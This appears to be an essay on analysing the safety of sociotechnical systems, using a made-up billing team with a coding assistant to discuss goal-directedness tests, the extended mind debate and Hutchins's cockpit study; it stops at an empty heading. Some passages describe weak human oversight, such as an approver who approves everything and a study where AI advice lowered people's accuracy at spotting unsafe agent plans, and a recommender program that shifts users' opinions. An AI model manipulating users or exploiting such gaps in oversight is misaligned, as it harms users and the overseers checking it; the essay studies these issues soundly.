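# Systems of people and tools as agents, and what human members change in their safety analysis

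## The question and the systems it concerns

A sociotechnical system is a set of people and technology that together produce results neither produces alone. Examples include hospitals, air traffic control rooms, and a shop with two staff and a till. Many of these systems push events in a steady direction. A newspaper, for example, comes out every morning regardless of who is on shift. Sometimes nobody in the system chose the direction. Some writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have become interested in such cases, partly because AI programs now work inside these systems, and partly because a group of people moving toward an outcome its members don't want is much like what these writers fear from a machine.

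Does it matter for a system's safety that some of its parts are human? Suppose an analyst has worked out how a system of programs could cause harm, then learns that one of the "programs" is a person. She may have to redo the analysis or only change a label on her diagram.

### A software team

The running example is a made-up but ordinary team. Four engineers maintain a company's billing software, which calculates what each customer owes and charges their card. They share a coding assistant, an AI program that reads and writes code when an engineer asks it to. The code is kept in a repository, a shared store of every file and the history of who changed it and when. Requests for work arrive as tickets, short notes that each describe one change. A fifth person, the approver, writes no code and decides what to release to customers.

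An engineer picks up a ticket, such as "add a discount for customers who pay yearly", and gives it to the assistant. The assistant reads the ticket and the relevant files, then drafts the code and some tests, which are small programs that run the code on sample cases and check the results against the expected ones. The engineer reads the draft, fixes what looks wrong and saves the result to the repository. Once a week, the approver reviews the changes alongside the tickets and test results, and either releases the new version or sends it back.

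A second team in the same company builds the website where customers see their prices. This team has its own engineers and tickets but uses the same assistant and repository.

The company counts it as a loss if customers pay a wrong amount or if their card details reach anyone outside the company. A late release is annoying but doesn't count as a loss. Another company might choose a different list, and the choice matters because an analyst who works back from a list of losses will find only the ways those losses could happen.

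### The coal mines behind the idea

The practice of studying people and equipment as one system comes from British coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The Evolution of Socio-technical Systems* (in a passage reproduced on the blog Eight to Late), recalled that in the newly nationalised industry productivity lagged behind mechanisation, many men were leaving for factory work, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. These figures describe the industry's troubles in general and don't isolate the effect of the new machinery. Eric Trist was a founder of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, which sent researchers to the mines. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, found that the mechanised longwall method had broken up miners' small, self-organising groups, and that both safety and output had depended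 on those groups. They concluded that designers have to fit the technical and social sides to each other, without subordinating either. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Socio-Technical Approach*, credit that study as the origin of treating each production unit as a "socio-technical system". They also compared conventional mining teams with "composite" ones, whose members each had several skills, exchanged shifts, shared one pay note equally and regulated their own work, which they called "responsible autonomy". By 1981 Trist was applying the analysis at three levels: the immediate work group, the whole organisation and society at large. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, describes how the idea was applied to the introduction of computer systems at work.

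The billing team is at the lowest of Trist's levels, and the company that houses both teams is at the next one up. An inspector who checked only the machinery in a longwall pit would have missed what Trist and Bamforth found, and someone who tests the coding assistant without watching the team use it would miss the same kind of thing.

### What a safety analysis looks for

A safety analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause a loss and for the constraints that prevent them. In the billing example, the analyst can work backwards from a loss, a customer paying the wrong amount, and ask what state the system would have to be in for that to happen. One answer is that the live version of the software applies the yearly discount twice whenever a customer changes plan mid-year.

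That state is a hazard, meaning a system state that can lead to a loss under some conditions in the world. The hazard exists from the moment of release, even though nobody has paid a wrong amount yet and nobody will if no customer changes plan this month. Analysts look for hazards because the team can control which version is live but not when customers change their plans.

The analyst then works out how the system could have reached that state. Perhaps the ticket left out mid-year changes. The assistant filled the gap with a guess and wrote tests that contained the same guess, so the tests passed. The engineer saw the passing tests, and the approver saw them a few days later. The analyst therefore proposes a constraint that no change to prices goes live until an engineer has checked it against a dozen invoices worked out by hand.

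*Controlling AGI Risk*, a forum essay on how society might contain very capable AI, defines a constraint as anything in a system that limits how an agent interacts with an object. An "agent" is whatever makes decisions and starts actions, and an "object" is whatever offers the agent some possibility of action. Constraints range from the physical, such as bolting a chair to the floor so that nobody can drop it off a roof, to the social, such as the shared view that dropping chairs on people is wrong. The billing team relies on both kinds, since software can block any release that lacks the approver's sign-off, but only habit and conscience make her read the changes before she signs.

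The approver is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must make a decision before a system's action can take effect. The definition doesn't require the decision to be a good one, so an approver who clicks "yes" to everything still satisfies it. Who counts as the human in the loop also depends on which system is being analyzed. It is the engineer who accepts or rejects the assistant's draft if the system is the assistant alone, and the approver if the system is the whole team.

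Alignment is agreement between what a system steers towards and either what the people affected want or a stated standard used in place of what they want. Writers on AI safety mostly apply the word to AI programs, but it can also apply to the billing team. Customers want to pay what they agreed to pay. The company might adopt a standard that is easier to check, such as charging the price shown on the website at the time of purchase. Billing can meet this standard without giving customers what they want. If the website team publishes too high a price, billing software that charges that price meets the standard, but customers overpay.

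Whether a system is aligned also depends on whose wants count. A reader who commented on *Controlling AGI Risk* distinguished value alignment, in which an AI behaves in line with the values of humanity generally, from operator alignment, in which it follows the spirit of its operators' instructions. If an engineer tells the assistant to make refunds hard to find, and it does so exactly as he meant, it shows good operator alignment. The affected customers would not call this alignment, and it does not meet the definition above.

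### Outcome Influencing Systems

Tristan Trim has put the question about human members in a very general form. He left a job as a technologist to take a computer science degree and work on AI alignment, as he explains in *TT Self Study Journal # 1*. In forum comments from 2025 onwards, he has promoted the concept of "Outcome Influencing Systems", which have preferences and use their capabilities to influence events towards the outcomes they prefer. The definition covers systems made of computer programs, living tissue, ideas held by many people, or a group of people working with computers and paper documents.

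Trim presents this as a generalisation of the AI alignment problem. In *Agent Foundations* he rejects several older descriptions of what to worry about, including "intelligent entities" and "utility maximizers" (agents that always choose whatever scores highest on some measure of value). He worries that a system will move the world towards outcomes contrary to people's own preferences, and he treats its intelligence as secondary. Both companies and computers can do this. On his account the billing team has capabilities, such as its skill with code and its access to customers' cards, and preferences, which need not match those of its five members. Its parts may belong to other systems at the same time, as a saw does when two carpenters share it.

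The remark about human members comes in a comment that compares this concept with a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who had described AI systems able to automate scientific and technological progress. Trim observes that groups of people with computers already drive such progress and use what they develop to speed up the next round. He adds that whether humans are part of the system "may be less important than one would naively assume". He doesn't specify what it is less important for, which could be how far the system gets or who deserves the blame when it does harm. The safety reading, which is the one at issue here, is that the hazards, the routes into them and the constraints that close those routes depend little on whether a given part is a person.

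The proposal is still a work in progress, and Trim writes in *Tristan's Projects* that he is "currently the only contributor." On that page he asks for either collaborators or people who can find enough flaws to justify dropping the idea. His vocabulary hasn't settled either, since in one comment he divides capability into skill, access to resources and versatility, and in another into skills, knowledge and access to resources. One forum reader told him that if the term were going to catch on, others would already be using it.

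The definition is also extremely broad. In *Ball+Gravity has a Downhill Preference*, Trim argues that a ball together with gravity prefers to roll downhill, and that this is the same kind of thing as a human preference. He concedes that he can't find where the ball's preference ends and its capability begins. Elsewhere he defends the breadth by arguing that it is better to include many cases first and sort them later. That may suit a theorist, but a safety analyst studying the billing team needs the cases already sorted, because she can't use a definition that includes a rolling ball to identify which systems will find a new route when she blocks the old one.

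A commenter on *Tristan's Projects* made a different complaint, that plenty of these systems are already safe, including thermostats and a lot of ordinary software. He said the trouble seems to lie with one type, powerful models based on deep learning (the technique behind today's AI assistants), which can do much more than ordinary software and are much harder to check than code a person can read. Trim answered that the safe systems may just be aligned well enough for the little they can do. He compared deep-learning models to C4, a plastic explosive that does no harm by itself and becomes dangerous once somebody makes it a component of something else.

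The comparison fits the billing team's assistant fairly well, since it does nothing until an engineer gives it a ticket, and its code reaches no customer until the approver approves it. It fits less well for a program that works unattended for days. It also doesn't really address the commenter's point about checking, because even if danger arises only in the whole system, some components are much easier to inspect than others. A forty-line pricing rule, a deep-learning model and a tired human approver require quite different methods of inspection.

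### Three questions in one

Trim's suggestion can't be tested until it is clear what the system is. The billing team clearly includes five people, but it's unclear whether it also includes the assistant, the tickets, or the website engineers who can edit files in the same repository. An analyst who leaves out the tickets will search the code and question the staff to find the origin of the double discount, and won't discover that the ticket was missing a sentence.

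Each of the five would say the system steers towards correct bills. But suppose the company ranks its teams by the number of tickets they close in a month. Small changes close tickets quickly, especially with the assistant's help, and nobody writes tickets for the old, tangled part of the pricing code that everyone avoids. The team keeps making small changes while that code gets worse. The team then seems to be steering towards closed tickets. Whether it literally is depends on what would happen if circumstances changed, for instance if the company stopped counting tickets.

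After establishing the system's boundary and direction, the analyst can use a swap test to check whether the human parts change the safety analysis. The test replaces the approver with a program that would have released and sent back exactly the versions she did. If the hazards, routes and constraints all stay the same, Trim's suggestion holds for that system.

*Controlling AGI Risk* gives a reason to expect that they won't. Society's existing controls on risk, such as laws, financial incentives and social convention, depend on human attributes, and the prospect of jail, fines or disapproval seems an unreliable deterrent for an AI. The approver knows she could lose her job over a bad release, a risk that the program replacing her doesn't face. But the swap test holds the record of her past decisions fixed, so the program reproduces whatever effect her fear of dismissal had on them. The difference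 would have to show up in cases that the record doesn't cover, such as a new kind of release or a week in which somebody pressures the approver to say yes.

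## When a system counts as directed at an outcome

An analyst needs a test for whether a system is directed at an outcome, and at which one, to decide whether the billing team steers towards correct bills or closed tickets. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests, which give different answers even for simple objects. Four cases show where they differ: a bottle cap (or a rock that happens to block a pipe), a thermostat, a firm that sets the price of its product, and the billing team.

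The loosest test is influence on outcomes, which is roughly Trim's definition. A bottle cap passes, since water is far more likely to stay in a capped bottle. Trim accepts this, adding that the cap has very weak capability and very narrow versatility. The rock passes for the same reason, and the thermostat, the firm and the team pass easily. But the team influences both the bills and the ticket count, so the analyst can't use this test to tell which one the team is directed at.

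### Movement towards a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposed a stricter test, under which an optimizing system moves from any of a wide range of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, and keeps heading there when something disturbs it. Flint imagines builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and takes down some walls, the builders put them back the next day, and the chamber still ends up with a house in it. But if someone moves one billiard ball a few inches while the balls are rolling, they will probably come to rest somewhere else.

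The bottle cap fails this test because the water is already in the bottle when someone screws the cap on, and if the water spills, the cap doesn't bring it back. *Defining optimization*, an online essay, treats the cap as the standard example of something that greatly narrows where the water can go without being an optimizer. The rock fails too, unless the current would push it back into the gap each time someone knocked it loose. It would then pass for the same reason as Flint's ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from wherever someone puts it.

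The thermostat passes if the analyst counts the heater and the room as part of the system, because the temperature recovers after someone opens a window. A firm passes if it returns to profit after losing a supplier, although a big enough shock will destroy it. The billing team restores deleted files from the repository's history, so it is certainly directed at some outcome. The analyst can identify that outcome by disturbing the bills and the ticket count separately. She might plant a wrong charge on a dummy customer's account without writing a ticket for it. If the charge is still there after three months, while the ticket count recovers within days of a public holiday, closed tickets appear to be the target.

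Flint also grades systems by how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb, and how large. A barrier across the valley stops the ball, but if the system includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot lifts it over. The constraints an analyst places on a system are barriers too. Flint also grades systems by retargetability, meaning how small a change would give the system a new target. Turning a dial retargets a thermostat, and one email about how the company will rank its teams might be enough to retarget the billing team.

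### The intentional stance

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, summarise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea as a choice between two ways of predicting a system. One can predict it from the laws that govern its parts (the physical stance), or ignore the parts and treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). The system counts as an agent if the intentional stance gives better predictions.

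Physics is enough to predict what the rock and the bottle cap will do, and crediting either with a wish adds nothing. The thermostat is a borderline case. "It wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder" correctly predicts that the heater will come on, but so does a one-line description of the switch. Anyone can guess that a firm may raise its prices when its only competitor closes, though nobody could predict those prices from the physics of its staff. The billing team might want either closed tickets or correct bills. In the first case, the old pricing code will stay untouched next month, and in the second, somebody will eventually open it.

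A goal can predict a system's behaviour well by coincidence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem for Orseau and colleagues' formal version of the stance, which counts a system as an agent when a goal gives a short description of its behaviour. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe does just what a perfect pipe-blocker would do, so a method that looks only at actual behaviour may count the rock as an agent.

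### Adaptation and the mouse

Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. The rock would be the same in a wider pipe, and a bottle cap would be the same on a wider bottle, so neither is an agent. A firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it is an agent.

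Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse scores 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it, so the average payoff of each choice is just the chance of getting the cheese:

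- going right pays 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left pays 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse should go right. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two payoffs swap, and a mouse that knows about the change and is after the cheese will go left instead. It should also switch if the cheese's likely location stays the same but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four.

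If both changes happen together, going right yields 0.70 again. A mouse that recalculates will then do the same as a mouse that always goes right out of habit, so the experimenter can't tell them apart. She has to pick a change that alters the best action and let the mouse find out about it, for instance over many trials.

The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse stands. The mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

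The analyst can run a version of this test on the billing team. The company announces that it will stop counting tickets and changes nothing else. If the engineers soon turn to the old pricing code, they had been choosing their work because of the count. If they carry on as before, the count wasn't the reason, and she should look for something else that rewards small changes. Even a clear result depends on what she included in her model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out what an agent really values, their procedure will label whatever leads to it as the goal. If the engineers' bonuses depend on the ranking and the analyst doesn't know about the bonuses, she will conclude that they value closed tickets for their own sake.

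### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat hasn't adapted, so by the adaptation test it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They conclude the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program generally doesn't, because its settings are frozen.

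Biehl and Virgo would decide whether a device is directed at an outcome without considering its designers. They would check whether its internal states can be read as beliefs that change correctly with new evidence, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. A thermostat might qualify by itself if someone found such a reading. The method requires knowing what goes on physically inside the system, which they admit is a strong assumption, and it is unworkable for a team of five people.

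Much of the billing team's software is like the thermostat. When the government changes the sales tax, the pricing rule keeps charging the old tax until an engineer rewrites it. The rule alone isn't directed at any outcome, but the rule and the engineers who maintain it adapt together. An analyst who tests only the rule will therefore underestimate the whole system's ability to adapt. If she blocks one way of overcharging customers, engineers rewarded for higher revenue might write another.

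How fast people adapt the system also matters. The billing team can change a rule within a week, while the thermostat's designers may not change its design until the next model. If all the engineers leave, the rule keeps running with the last direction they gave it.

The coding assistant falls between the rule and the engineers. Its maker fixed its general behavior in training, but it can read a ticket about the new tax and write different code, so it does some of the adapting itself. It would do more if the company let it watch the live bills and correct the code without a ticket. The team's software would adapt either way, and under the adaptation test it doesn't matter whether a person or a program does the adapting.

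### A score instead of a verdict

Directedness may also come in degrees. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the adaptation test gives only a yes or a no, and that the answer can depend on how the modeller labels the variables. The mouse, for example, counts as an agent under one labelling but not another, although the causal structure is essentially the same. They propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does.

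In their simpler example, a mouse looks for cheese that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and walks towards it 80% of the time.

1. Choose a decision and a goal. The decision is which way to walk, and the goal gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success the mouse could reach, find the most random behaviour that still reaches it. For a single choice, this behaviour picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected payoff). At β = 0 the mouse is tossing a coin, and as β grows it picks the better action more reliably.
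3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. It walks towards the cheese four times as often as away from it, and the two payoffs differ by 2, so exp(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2.
4. Compare that prediction with a coin toss. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 under the goal and ln 0.5 = −0.69 under the coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that wandered at random would score 0. Doubling the payoffs doesn't change the score, and a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

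MacDermott and colleagues also tested the score in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown onto a cliff. An agent that played perfectly scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but 16.8 when it was three squares wide and 18.9 when it was four. Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of aiming for it, because many ways of behaving would reach it. Similarly, the billing team's record of sending out some bill every month is weak evidence of what the team is aiming for. A record of bills correct to the penny through several tax changes would be much stronger evidence.

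The rock and the bottle cap score 0 because neither can do more than one thing. The thermostat gets the top score for an on-off choice because the goal of a steady temperature predicts its switching perfectly. It would keep that score with the altered heater, since the score is unsigned and a system that always does the worst thing for a goal scores as high as one that always does the best thing. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an optional minus sign for harmful behaviour, which would show the problem after the alteration, but a score taken beforehand would not. They acknowledge that the score doesn't necessarily carry over to new conditions, which are what an analyst is asking about when she adds a constraint.

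The firm and the billing team are harder to score because the calculation requires both records of past behaviour and information about how things would have turned out under other choices.

### Whether directedness can be measured objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen argue that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a system fits the model somebody chose for it. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every way of walking is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is searching for it looks the same as one that isn't. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that pulls the mouse in no matter which way it walks, even random walking looks like success.

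Their objection about how finely to distinguish goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. The billing team could be aiming for bills that match what customers agreed to, bills that match the website, or bills that nobody complains about, and in an ordinary month the same bills would meet all three goals. The number of possible goals has no obvious limit.

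Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each choosing its move based on what the other will do, and show that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A similar situation arises when engineers write code with the approver's likely questions in mind and the approver knows that they do.

Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a program to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They acknowledge that the program may have been the problem. One failure on small networks also doesn't show much about what better methods could find.

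The odd cases are the easiest to answer because MacDermott and colleagues treat their score as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A grid with no cheese provides no evidence about a preference for cheese, so an experimenter who wants to test for that preference should use a grid that contains some.

A safety analyst doesn't need to identify a system's one true goal, which the fineness of goals makes difficult. She has a list of losses, and she wants to know whether the team will find another route to one of them if she closes the first. If two descriptions of the team's goal predict the same response to every change she might make, she doesn't need to choose between them. If they predict different responses to some change, she can make that change and observe what the team does. For example, she could test whether the team aims to match the website or to charge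 what customers agreed to by showing a wrong price on the website to a dummy customer only.

The two mice are a reason to choose a coarser model. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning program with two parts, one that picks actions and one that predicts their rewards. They show that it can be modelled accurately either as two agents or, with fewer variables, as one. The analyst can likewise treat the billing team as a single decision-maker, which spares her the reasoning about who expects what from whom, though she can no longer see which member did what. (Whether a group really has goals of its own takes further argument.)

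As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, what counts as a decision or a goal still depends on which variables the modeller includes. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people measure it all the time, so this dependence doesn't make the answer arbitrary. But an analyst who has left out the bonuses gets a wrong answer without any sign that it is wrong.

The adaptation test also exposed a mistake in a theoretical proposal. A program that recommends videos or articles may push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding such a program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. They concluded from a causal diagram that the program would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues noticed that developers usually build such a model from records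 of how users reacted to past recommendations. If people began to react differently, the predictions would change, and so would the program's recommendations. The program would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using these measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. An analyst who uses the measures this way has little to disagree with them about.

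### Are bottle caps too much?

One objection to a definition that covers bottle caps is that it covers everything and so explains nothing. Trim answers that someone who cares whether the water stays in the bottle should care about the cap, whatever goes on inside it. This is right as advice on what to put in an inventory, because a missing cap or a missing line in the pricing code can cause a loss.

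But the cap raises the same difficulty as the rolling ball, because the definition doesn't pick out the systems that will get round a constraint. Strength of influence is different from readiness to adapt, so it wouldn't help for Trim to reply that the cap is at the weak end of a scale of capability. A dam keeps a whole valley dry but can't switch to another way of holding back the water. A clerk who dislikes a new form may well find a way round it within days, even though he has almost no influence.

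The useful category is therefore narrower than Trim's. An outcome-directed system tends to bring about certain outcomes and would act differently if its actions had different effects. The bottle cap and the rock do not count, and neither does the rolling ball, even though it passes Flint's test. The thermostat counts only as part of a system that includes the people who design it. The firm and the billing team both count, although the analyst has to run her experiments before she can say what the team is directed at.

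A safety analysis should also cover things that aren't directed at an outcome. The double discount isn't directed at anything, but it still charges customers the wrong amount. The analyst can fix it and expect it to stay fixed, at least until someone rewrites the code. But if she finds that the team is directed at closed tickets, she should expect the engineers to look for the quickest way around any check she adds.

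## When a tool or document is part of the system

The analyst starts her list of the billing team's parts with its five people, but what else to include is harder to decide. The team depends on its tickets, repository and coding assistant, the electricity supply, and the government web page that gives the sales tax rates. She can't treat all of these as part of the team, so she needs a way to tell a component from something the system merely uses. Philosophers have argued over the same problem in the much smaller system of a man and his notebook.

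### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, start with the game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen with a button, including the time to choose the button. They often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. If a player had a brain implant that turned shapes just as the button does, most people would count the turning as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no difference between the implant and the button except location. Their general rule, the parity principle, is that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

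The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this part of the argument, which concerns processing, from a more contentious part about beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, remembers the address and walks to the same place. The argument then goes like this:

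1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind.
2. Her stored information counts as a belief because of its role. It is there when she needs it, and together with her wish to see the exhibition it explains where she walks.
3. The notebook entry has the same role for Otto.
4. The entry is outside Otto's skin, but anyone who rejects it for that reason alone is assuming the point in dispute.
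5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

Critics often reply that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark answers in *Memento's Revenge* that nobody describes Inga as first believing that the address is in her memory. Otto consults his notebook as unthinkingly as she consults her memory, so the extra step adds nothing to the explanation. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, though the two men differ only in their notebooks.

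Clark gives three conditions that an outside resource must meet to count as part of someone's mind:

- **Reliable access:** the resource is dependably available, and the person typically consults it.
- **Ready use:** the person can easily get at the information when he needs it.
- **Trust:** he accepts what he finds more or less automatically, much as he would accept a clear memory.

The 1998 paper also mentioned that Otto had once consciously accepted each entry, but Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that this was necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. Clark thinks that neither a book in his home library nor Google on a phone meets the conditions. Google fails because people don't usually accept search results without scrutiny. Another person could occasionally meet the conditions, and Clark and Chalmers suggest a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals.

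Clark's condition of trust is awkward for a safety analyst because the coding assistant counts as part of an engineer's mind only once the engineer stops reading its drafts critically. An engineer who has stopped checking the drafts will catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied 416 people who judged such things as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and pooled their answers in groups of three. On questions that an AI model had got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups who saw the model's three best answers, with reasons, were right 20.6% of the time. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed (62.5% unaided and 61.7% with help), so an analyst who looked only at the total would have missed the drop. The comparison was observational and doesn't prove that the help caused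 the drop, although a different kind of help from a different model was associated with a similar drop.

### Causes and parts

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a person's thinking because it interacts closely with that person. They open with a joke about this mistake, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." Nerve cells, for example, make muscles contract, but they aren't part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa say Clark ought to tell us what makes a process cognitive.

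Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, denies that defenders of the extended mind confuse causes with parts. He says they are arguing that some things people had classed as mere causes are really parts, and he agrees that they need a criterion to make the case.

Adams and Aizawa hold that thinking must involve content that doesn't depend on convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because readers of English agree on what the marks mean, whereas nobody had to agree on what Inga's brain states mean. Clark objects that people also think in conventional symbols, for instance when they picture two overlapping circles to work out what two sets have in common. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention fixes the meaning of circles on paper, but that this doesn't show it fixes the meaning of the mental picture.

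That answer seems right, but their criterion still rules out less than they want. They admit that it is unclear how much of a cognitive process must have this kind of content, and they exclude only processes that have none. The ink alone fails the criterion, but when Otto looks up an address, the process also includes plenty of activity in his brain, so the process as a whole could pass.

Adams and Aizawa also make an empirical argument. Human memory follows regular patterns, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, and they doubt that any such patterns cover people together with all their notebooks, phones and photo albums. Clark replies that the processes inside the brain may turn out to be just as mixed. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could extend beyond the head and deny only that anybody has shown a case of it.

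Another objection is that once the notebook is let in, there is no stopping. Otto often uses the telephone directory too, and he can look things up on the internet, but it would be absurd to say that he believes everything in them. Critics call this cognitive bloat. Requiring that Otto once accepted each entry would keep the directory out, but Rowlands shares the doubt about that requirement. He proposes instead that a process is cognitive if it meets four conditions:

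1. It transforms structures that carry information.
2. Its proper function is to make information available that wasn't available before.
3. It does so by producing a state in someone that represents the world.
4. It belongs to that someone.

When an astronomer looks at Saturn's rings through a telescope, the telescope's workings meet the first three conditions, so whether they count as cognitive depends on ownership. Rowlands compares ownership to digestion. If surgeons routed a patient's gut through an outside machine that added missing enzymes, the digestion would still be the patient's, because it would still break down the patient's food and supply the patient's body with energy. Likewise, a cognitive process belongs to whoever's mental life it is integrated into. Rowlands doesn't work out what kind of integration is required, and argues only that people who think the mind is confined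 to the head also need to explain it. Ownership is therefore a plausible remedy for bloat, but not yet a precise one.

The analyst can leave the dispute about minds open, because she hasn't claimed that the billing team has a mind, and both sides can predict that Otto's twin will go to 51st Street. But to count something as a component of the team, she has to say what it does there. Counting it only because it affects the team would repeat the mistake behind the joke.

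### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched ship navigators at work and treated the team and its instruments as one system that calculates. He concluded that a group with its equipment can have cognitive properties that none of its members has. Clark and Chalmers cite the nautical slide rule from his book as a case of someone handing part of a calculation to an object.

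Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, also from 1995, draws on more than 100 airliner flights he observed from the cockpit. A jet has to slow down to land, and as it slows, the crew must extend panels on the wings, called slats and flaps, that let it fly safely at lower speeds. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Flying too slowly for the setting can make the wing lose lift close to the ground.

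In the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the crew deals with this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is little else to do:

1. The pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from a gauge and turns a booklet of cards to the page for that weight. The page for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots as the minimum with slats and flaps in, 177 with only the slats out, and 128 as the landing speed with the flaps fully out.
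2. He props the card up where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. The other pilot reads them back.
3. Each pilot slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of his own airspeed dial.
4. Ten or fifteen minutes later the aircraft slows and the needle approaches a marker. The flying pilot calls for the next wing setting, and his colleague moves the lever.

By the last step, neither pilot has to recall a number. They only have to see how close the needle is to a marker and know which setting the marker stands for. Hutchins thinks it's wrong to call the markers memory aids, as people usually do, because they don't improve the pilots' own memories. The crew stored the result of a calculation in the position of the markers and used it later to decide when to move the flaps. He calls this whole process the cockpit's memory. The pilots may remember the speeds as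 well, but a complete theory of human memory wouldn't explain how the cockpit remembers them.

This is why he took the crew and its instruments as his unit of analysis. This was also practical, because he could see the card, the markers and the lever but would have had to guess what was in the pilots' heads.

Watching also revealed things that weren't in the design. Another marker, orange and about ten knots wide, shows the target speed for the final approach. The pilot who isn't flying has to speak up if the speed is more than five knots off target. Instead of subtracting, he can check whether the needle is pointing at any part of the marker. Hutchins learned from an engineer who had specified the equivalent dial for the Boeing 757 and 767 that the specification didn't give the width of the marker's base. An analyst who took her list of parts from the design documents would have no reason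 to think that changing the width could matter.

Hutchins gives a stylised account of normal procedure. His study is good evidence about where the information is and how it moves, but it doesn't measure how much safety the markers add, because he didn't compare crews with and without them.

### Joint cognitive systems

Engineers had reached a similar view while designing control rooms and decision software. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods describes a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and modify what it does. A person is such a system, and a program might be. Woods and Erik Hollnagel had argued in 1983 that a person and a program working together can form a single system of this kind, called a joint cognitive system.

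Woods worried about software that offered expert advice. Its designers tested whether the program's answers were usually right, then left a human to type in the data and catch the bad answers. He quoted a complaint from chip design, where a program would lay out a whole circuit except for five wires. The engineer was supposed to connect those, but he didn't know why the program had put everything else where it had, so he had to rethink the layout from scratch. Woods's standard was that the human and the program together should do better than either could alone.

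That standard is still hard to meet. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the AI model was right on 65.3% of questions, slightly more than the unaided human groups. The model and the groups often erred on different questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried many automatic ways of choosing between the two answers. Even the best method for each of 260 set-ups scored, on average, 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone. So the billing team's company can't use separate reports on the assistant's accuracy and the engineers' skill to work out how well they catch pricing mistakes together.

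### Three tests for the team's tools

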